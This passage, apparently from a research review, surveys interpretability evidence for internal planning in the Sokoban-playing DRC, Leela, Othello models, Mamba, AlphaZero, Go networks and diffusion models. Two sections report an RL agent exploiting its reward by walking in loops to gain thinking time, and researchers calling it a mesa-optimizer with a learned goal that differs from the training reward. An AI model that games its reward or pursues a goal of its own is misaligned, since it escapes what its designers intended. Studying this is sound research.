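The route can't work because the player would have to stand to the left of the box to push it right along the corridor, and the box blocks the way there. The box would also cut the player off from another box and target at the lower left. Over the next few ticks, the arrows through the corridor disappear, and the probe shows a longer route that avoids the corridor. This happens within the first two steps of the level.

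In other levels, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target, then one box's route switches to a free target. Routes often grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet, and several can grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel form of bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from the start and the goal at the same time.

These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they don't prove it. The first arrows might be a rough guess based on distance, and later ticks might replace them without testing the first route. Bush and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate particular patterns, and the network also failed at times. For example, when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the decoded plan sometimes stayed the same.

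A more systematic experiment used levels with a dead-end corridor. One box and its target lie at the far end, and a second target lies at the entrance with a box right next to it. Pushing that second box onto its target right away earns a point but seals the corridor, so the player has to move it aside first. With a corridor of 2 squares, the network solved at least half of the levels without extra thinking steps. With a corridor of 14 squares, it needed three to do so. In the longest corridors, the probe showed the player's planned path growing backwards from the far end. Once the path reached the entrance, the plan for the nearby box changed.

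This is better evidence that the network uses thinking steps to extend a plan, because the time it needs grows with the distance the plan has to cover. A heuristic against sealing corridors would also need time to carry information along the corridor, but it wouldn't need to mark the path square by square.

### Changing the route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses these representations by editing its state in levels with a short and a long route. Without edits, the network takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares along the short route, and the probe's direction for moving along the long route to one square at its start. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. They did this for the player's route in 200 levels and for a box's route in another 200, and compared the results with those from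 adding random directions of similar size. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Layer edited | Player's route, probe directions | Player's route, random | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edits specified only the start of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest itself. In the published examples, the decoded plan also switched to the long route within four steps. The random directions are a weaker control than their average success rates suggest, because those rates varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The clearest comparison is for box routes in layer 3, where random directions almost never worked.

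Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on standard hard levels instead. Changing the predicted direction of a box made it move as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have left the box stuck. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, the success rate was 82.5%. The corresponding rates for the player's direction were 7.1% and 20.7%, far below those of Bush and colleagues, who edited several squares at once in levels where either route led to a solution. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

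### Plans and thinking time during training

If the network uses extra time to improve its plans, it should begin to benefit from that time at the same point in training as it begins to form plans. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the two facts and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the copy solved with five thinking steps than without them. The two measures rose together, and the copies benefited reliably from extra time only once the probes could read the facts fairly well.

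This correlation is weak evidence on its own, since many abilities improve over the same period of training. A second measurement makes it more convincing. When the researchers gave the trained network five thinking steps (15 ticks), the decoded plan matched the network's later behaviour more and more closely over those ticks.

Taufeeque and colleagues examined levels that their network solved only when it had six thinking steps. Without those steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Such a push earns an immediate reward but can block the remaining boxes. With the extra time, the network had a longer plan before it made a push that it couldn't undo.

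### Why the player walks in circles

In some levels, the DRC moves the player in a small loop back to the same square without touching a box. Each step loses 0.1 points in the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, but they suspected that training rewards the loops because walking gives the network more time to compute.

The reward makes this plausible. A two-step loop loses 0.2 points, and finishing the level earns 10. Ignoring discounting and the rewards for individual boxes, the loop increases the expected total reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 2 percentage points.

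Several results support the explanation. Most loops begin within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least complete. At the start of a loop, the F1 score of the decoded box plan averaged 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other levels. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 at other times. These comparisons could partly reflect harder levels, which might cause both poor plans and loops, so the interventions matter more:

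- Six forced thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early loops.
- When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the player followed the same path afterwards for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- When they retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower cost than moving, it stood still more often, while the total number of steps spent looping or standing still stayed about the same.

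The last result shows that the walking itself has little value. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a minority of the loops may be accidental.

### Channels that store the route

The probes show where the network stores its plan but not how it computes one. In the later *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of their DRC and found that they could read the plan without probes. In many channels, high activity on a square means that a box or the player will move off it in one particular direction. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on each square from which a box will later move right.

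They classified 59 channels as path channels. To test this, they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board and its other channels. The share of medium levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

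Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two plans for the same square. If one box will cross the square going right and another will later cross it going down, a long-term channel can hold the second move until the first is over.

### How the network extends and discards routes

The network builds its routes with what Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that determines how activity on one square affects the squares around it. In a simplified form that leaves out the network's gates, the activity R of the "box right" channels at column x changes as follows:

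R_new(x) = a R(x − 1) + b R(x + 1) + c(x)

The first term extends a route forwards. If a box moves right from column x − 1, it arrives at x and may continue from there. The second term extends a route backwards, because a box that has to move right from x + 1 could have arrived there from x. The last term, c(x), depends on the board. It is positive near boxes and targets, where routes begin, and negative at walls and other places where a route must stop.

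If a box is in column 1 and a target is in column 5 of an empty row, activity starts at column 1, the box's square, and at column 4, next to the target. One update later, it has spread forwards to column 2 and backwards to column 3, and the two parts meet. Other kernels let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so routes tend to continue in a straight line until something blocks the way.

The same kernels remove routes that fail. In one large level, a route grows backwards from the target and reaches a junction. It follows the straight branch, turns at a wall and runs into another. The negative activity at that second wall spreads back along the branch and weakens it. The other branch then becomes active and eventually connects with the route from the box.

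To check that the negative activity causes this change, Taufeeque and colleagues reversed its sign near the second wall. The network no longer gave up the failed branch, and its plan ran through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, taken from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. Reversing the sign preserved that part in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative activity also has other functions.

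This resolves much of the doubt about the decoded examples. An obstacle at the far end of a route causes the network to abandon the route, so the network is doing more than replacing an early guess with a later one. The mechanism consists of simple local rules, as the heuristics account would predict, but the rules operate on future moves and combine into a procedure that works for many layouts.

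The procedure also works on boards larger than the 10×10 ones (including the outer walls) used in training. With a modified output stage that accepts larger boards, the network solved zigzag levels up to 15×15. It failed on longer ones, even with more thinking steps, because activity faded along the route. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and update the internal state by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25×25. Multiplying them by 1.4 could make the activity chaotic and trap the network in a bad plan.

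### Does the DRC search?

In their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They found no sign that the network represented two plans at once, and they could not decode a value for each plan.

The later study did find two plans at once. In a level where a box has two equally good routes, right then down or down then right, both are active at first. The short-term path channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so the route with slightly stronger activation soon suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed active.

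This meets the definition of search used here, since the network represents two continuations and selects one through direct competition. Leela's two lines of play might be compared only when the network converts its scores into probabilities. The DRC's comparison is crude, though, because it seems to select the route that connects first, which is usually but not always the shortest. The researchers started the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. It selected the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, it selected the shorter one.

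Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the DRC a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that pursues a goal of its own through internal optimisation. They treat the activity in its path channels as a learned measure of value that differs from the training reward because it does not depend on a route's length. The evidence for a planning procedure is strong, but it is less clear that the activity represents a goal. It could equally measure how well supported a route is at that moment.

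The explanation is also incomplete. It covers how the network routes a single box much better than the order in which it moves several, and the researchers can't yet explain when the network switches from one box to another. Small changes that should be irrelevant, such as moving the player by one square, sometimes change the plan. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, so the mechanism isn't peculiar to one training run.

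### Comparison with Leela

| Test | Leela | DRC |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a future step | 3rd move in selected puzzles, weaker evidence beyond the 5th | Most box moves up to 50 steps ahead |
| Dependence on it | Strong in sacrifices, weaker elsewhere | Edits redirect whole routes, and erasing stored routes more than halves the success rate |
| Shaping earlier steps | Disturbing the 3rd move makes the 1st less likely | A dead end changes the route that leads to it |
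| Comparing alternatives | Two lines present, but no clear interaction | Competing routes for a box suppress each other |
| Ordinary inputs | Mostly puzzles that a weaker network fails | Standard levels, with hand-made ones for many details |

The DRC gives clearer results on all five tests, particularly the third and fourth, partly because Sokoban is easier to study. A box route is a chain of neighbouring squares, which a convolutional network can store in the same layout. Unlike in chess, no opponent interferes with the route, so the DRC results don't show that a network could learn to search through an opponent's options in the same way.

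### Recurrence and reinforcement learning

Leela applies 15 layers per move, and the version that researchers studied starts afresh each time. The DRC has nine layers per action but carries its state forward, so after six thinking steps it has applied 54 layers to the same board. It can also use the same set of kernels to extend a route at any distance. By contrast, the small transformer that traced paths through trees needed a separate layer for each backward step. A language model can lengthen its chain of computation only by writing tokens.

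But a network probably doesn't need recurrence to represent a plan. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. both report evidence of internal plans in ResNets trained on Sokoban. Recurrence adds the ability to continue working on a plan from one step to the next.

Some of the differences may instead come from reinforcement learning. A language model in training always receives the correct earlier words, but the DRC must continue from the positions its own moves create, and a bad push can lose it the reward for the whole level. Training therefore directly favors better early choices, even when their effects appear much later. Leela's training falls between the two, since it learns to predict the results of a search rather than learning from the consequences of its own moves.

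Guez and colleagues provide some evidence that architecture matters separately from the training method. When they trained DRC networks to imitate an expert's moves, DRC(3,3) again generalised better to new levels than a version with one layer and one tick. Researchers could test whether reinforcement learning is necessary for the internal plans by training one DRC with it and another to imitate the first one's moves, then looking for path channels in both. The walking in circles, at least, seems to depend on rewards, because imitating an expert would not teach a network to do this unless the expert did it too.

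## Convolutional, state-space, encoder-decoder and diffusion models

Nearly all the evidence for look-ahead comes from transformers that generate one token at a time, from Leela, and from the DRC, the recurrent network that plays Sokoban. Most studies of other kinds of network test whether the network represents the current position rather than future moves. Some diffusion models predict future moves, but only because their developers trained them to.

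### Othello and chess boards in other sequence models

In an encoder-decoder model, an encoder reads the whole input, using context on both sides of each token, and a decoder then writes the output one token at a time. The seven language models that Yuan and Søgaard trained on Othello include encoder-decoder models such as T5 and BART, so a model doesn't need OthelloGPT's decoder-only design to represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard tested whether the models learn the layout of the board, not whether they represent later moves, so their results are evidence of state tracking.

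State-space models such as Mamba have no attention heads with which to go back to earlier tokens. They compress what they have read into a hidden state and update it with each new token. In simplified form,

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

where x_t is the current input and the matrices A_t and B_t depend on that input.

*Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, a self-published report by HaileyStormC, compared a Mamba model and a transformer, each with 50 million parameters and trained on the same human games. Against a weak Leela network, Mamba won 74.9% of games and the transformer 71.2%. After 20 random opening moves, the figures fell to 45.6% and 42.4%. HaileyStormC also used linear probes to test whether Mamba's activations encoded Leela's evaluation of the position and the material balance, which counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, and so on.

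The probes did not test for the contents of individual squares, but the material balance is indirect evidence of a board representation. Chess notation gives the square of a capture but not the captured piece, so the model has to track what stood on that square to keep count. However, neither probe tests for a future move, and a network could use rules of thumb to estimate who is winning.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained a transformer and three recurrent models, including the newer Mamba-3, on 10 million human games to output the full chess position after every move. A prediction counts as correct only if all 75 parts of the position are right, including the contents of the 64 squares, castling rights and move counters.

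At about 3 and 8 million parameters, the recurrent models were much more accurate than the transformer. From about 18 million parameters, most of the differences disappeared on human games, but the architectures still differed on games of random legal moves at the largest size, about 40 million. Because the models were trained to output the correct position, the results show how well each architecture can track a board, not whether it would learn to do so by predicting moves.

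### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a convolutional network with tree search and learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues tried to predict human chess concepts from the network's activations at different stages of training. They could predict many of them accurately, although the network had never seen a human game. Many concepts became predictable around the time the network's knowledge of openings improved rapidly.

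Such concepts describe the current position, and McGrath and colleagues did not test whether the network represents particular future moves. If anything, the results show that AlphaZero has the concepts that good heuristics would need.

Two later studies examine plans more directly, but they study the network together with its search program. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes new chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero and taught to four leading grandmasters, using lines from AlphaZero's tree search to explain them. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also interprets Leela's network together with its search. When a search program supplies the future positions, a concept that matches a plan does not show that the network could work out that plan in a single pass.

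### Ladders in Go

The ladder, a pattern in Go, seems well suited to testing look-ahead. The attacker repeatedly threatens to capture a chain of stones, and the defender escapes each threat by adding one more stone. The chain zigzags across the board until it meets a stone that saves it or runs out of room. The right first move can therefore depend on a stone at the other end of the board, dozens of moves away.

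*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) uses 1,655,000 ladders from games on the Go server Tygem, with equal numbers of escapes and captures. Each trained network was frozen, and a small added output stage was trained to predict whether the defender escapes. The paper relates its results to an earlier finding from ELF OpenGo that AlphaZero-style Go programs struggle to recognise ladders fully.

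Even perfect predictions would not show that a network looks ahead. Experienced players often judge a ladder by checking whether a friendly stone lies on its diagonal path, and a network could learn the same shortcut without representing any of the moves. A stronger test, modeled on the Sokoban experiments, would probe each point for whether the ladder will reach it, then edit those representations to see whether the first move changes.

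*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used linear probes to predict which Go terms, such as "ladder", appear in commentary on a position. The probes' inputs were activations from two Go networks that differ in architecture and training. A commentator may mention a ladder whether or not it works, so this tests whether the networks represent the pattern, not whether they represent its outcome.

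The strong Go program KataGo is a poor test case because its network receives information about ladders as input and so doesn't have to compute them itself. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), 4 of the 18 input values for each point on the board concern ladders. Three mark stones that a ladder can capture now or could have captured one or two turns earlier, and the fourth marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder.

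### A chess model trained on future positions

A diffusion language model starts with an output made entirely of blanks, or masks. In each pass it predicts every blank, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. Later parts of the output can therefore influence earlier ones, which is impossible in a model that writes strictly from left to right.

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffuSearch, a chess model with 7 million parameters. Given a position, the model uses discrete diffusion to fill in the next move, the resulting position, the reply, and so on, for four moves in total. Stockfish supplied the moves for training. The model fills in the sequence over 20 rounds, and the program then plays the first move.

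After training on positions from 10,000 games, DiffuSearch solved 39.5% of the test puzzles. A transformer trained to predict only the next move solved 4.0%, and the same transformer with a tree search of 100 simulations solved 6.9%. With 100,000 games, the figures were 58.5%, 20.8% and 20.7%.

DiffuSearch's first move was almost always legal. About half of its predictions for the fourth move were legal, compared with 1.6% of random guesses from the move vocabulary. To test indirectly whether these predictions help the model choose its first move, Ye and colleagues changed the futures in the training data. The table shows how often the model's first move matched Stockfish's.

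| Future in the training data | Matching moves |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| Random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
| Random moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

About 90% of the improvement remains when the future moves are random (17.4 of 19.2 percentage points). A random reply gives little information about how a good opponent would respond, so following the best line can't explain most of the gain. The model may benefit mainly from learning how moves change the board. It could also evaluate the position right after its own move, which it predicts almost perfectly. That would mean looking only one move ahead, which is far less search than the paper's title suggests.

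The order in which a model generates the sequence also matters. An ordinary transformer trained on the same sequences matched Stockfish's move only 27.4% of the time. It has to choose its move before it predicts what follows, whereas DiffuSearch can revise the move afterwards. Researchers could test more directly whether DiffuSearch does this by overwriting the predicted reply between rounds and checking whether the first move changes. Ye and colleagues did not run this test.

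### Filling in a path from the goal

In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right transformers on Bachmann and Nagarajan's path task, in which the model has to choose the arm that leads to the goal. Both kinds of model were built from the same 12-layer network.

The left-to-right transformers learned the task in most settings, which limits Bachmann and Nagarajan's negative result. These models saw up to 50 million different examples instead of 200,000, and were also trained to predict the description of the graph. Without training on the description, they still failed after 50 million examples. Accuracy rose in two jumps, and Trainin and colleagues suggest that the models first learned to follow single connections and only later to choose the arm.

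The diffusion models needed far fewer examples than the left-to-right transformers because they filled in the path from the goal backward, so each new node required only one connection. When the researchers asked for the first step alone, the diffusion models had nowhere to write the later nodes, and their advantage disappeared.

The researchers also made a trained diffusion model fill in several nodes per pass, on graphs with two arms and paths of 20 nodes. On average, it predicted over 99% of nodes correctly when it filled in one or two per pass, 76% with four, and 36% with eight. With eight, accuracy in the middle of the path fell to about 4%. The model evidently traces little of the path within a single pass.

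Trainin and colleagues conclude that these models found a shortcut instead of learning to look ahead. The models use later nodes to choose earlier ones, but they generate the later nodes first. This is more like a language model writing out its reasoning than like the small transformer that traced back through a tree within a single forward pass.

They also trained a Mamba model on the task. Its activations separated nodes by their distance from the centre more clearly than the diffusion model's did, and in many layers more clearly than the transformer's. The researchers measured this while the model processed the description of the graph, which comes before the goal, so the activations can't yet contain a plan for reaching that goal. The representation may help Mamba plan later, but showing this would require a separate test.

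### Early answers in a diffusion language model

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025; not the OthelloGPT team), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, looked for early answers in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that writes ordinary text. They gave it school mathematics problems from the GSM8K data set and recorded when the correct answer first became its top prediction, even if the model had not yet fixed those words.

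| How the model chose which predictions to keep | By 25% of the steps | By 50% of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident, in blocks of 32 tokens | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Most confident, with "Answer:" added near the end | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| At random, over the whole output | 88.5% | 97.2% |

These percentages include only problems the model eventually got right, and they count the first time the correct answer appears, even if the prediction later changes. Halfway through decoding in random order, the model has already filled in about half of the output, including parts of the later reasoning and sometimes the answer itself, which makes the high figures for that order less surprising.

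The first row is more informative. With blocks of 32 tokens in an output of 256, the model has written only the first half of its text at the halfway point, yet it already predicts the correct answer in about a quarter of these cases. Adding "Answer:" raises this share sharply, perhaps because it marks where the answer belongs.

The researchers also built a procedure that fills in all the remaining text at once when the model is confident enough about the answer. It reduced the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4 with little loss of accuracy, so the remaining steps often add nothing to the answer. But this doesn't show that the early answer shapes the reasoning that precedes it in the text. One test would be to replace the predicted answer with a wrong one and check whether the remaining reasoning changes to fit.

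### Architecture and training method

In the table, "mixed" means the result depends on the model or task, and "unresolved" means the published tests don't rule out other explanations. A dash means there appears to be no published test.

| Network | Architecture | Training | Future step decoded | Output depends on it | Shapes earlier steps | Compares alternatives | Ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
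| OthelloGPT | Causal transformer | Next move | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yuan and Søgaard's models | Several, including encoder-decoder | Next Othello move | – | – | – | – | – |
| Language models | Causal transformer | Next token, often followed by instruction training | Passed | Passed | Mixed | Unresolved | Mixed |
| Leela | Transformer over the board | Results of a search | Passed | Passed | Passed | Unresolved | Mostly selected puzzles |
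| DRC | Recurrent convolutional | Reinforcement learning | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed for routes of one box | Passed |
| AlphaZero | Convolutional | Self-play with search | – | – | – | – | – |
| Go networks | Convolutional, some with transformer layers | Varied | Outcome of ladders only | – | – | – | – |
| Mamba chess model | State-space | Next character | – | – | – | – | – |
| DiffuSearch | Diffusion transformer | Stockfish's future moves | Passed, by design | – | – | – | Decoding only |
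| Path-finding diffusion model | Diffusion transformer | Masked nodes | Failed for many steps in one pass | – | – | – | – |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion transformer | Masked words | Final answers, in some cases | – | – | – | – |

As the table shows, the networks with the best evidence of planning-like computation differ in both architecture and training, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to either one alone.

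Few studies vary one factor at a time. Walker and Lyons, and also HaileyStormC, trained different architectures on the same data, but they measured state tracking and playing strength rather than planning. The ResNets trained on Sokoban are a more useful comparison because they share the DRC's training method but not its recurrence.

The effects of architecture and training are hard to separate in diffusion models, even in principle. Standard next-token training needs causal attention, because a model that could see the later words would copy them. So when Trainin and colleagues or Ye and colleagues switch to diffusion, they change both the attention and the training objective. Trainin and colleagues found that released diffusion language models did better than left-to-right ones on Sudoku and on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, but those models also differed in size and training data.

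Researchers could make a more direct comparison by training a convolutional network on the same search records that Leela's transformer learned from. Such a network also has activations for each square, so they could patch the activations at the square of the third move, as Jenner and colleagues did. If the effect were just as strong, the transformer architecture would not be essential to Leela's look-ahead.

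The rhyme experiments would be harder to transfer to a state-space model such as Mamba. Nearly all of Mamba's information about the first line of a couplet has to pass through its hidden state at the line break, so changing that state would affect the rhyme whether or not the model had planned it. A test for planning should therefore check whether the words in the middle of the second line change to suit the new rhyme.
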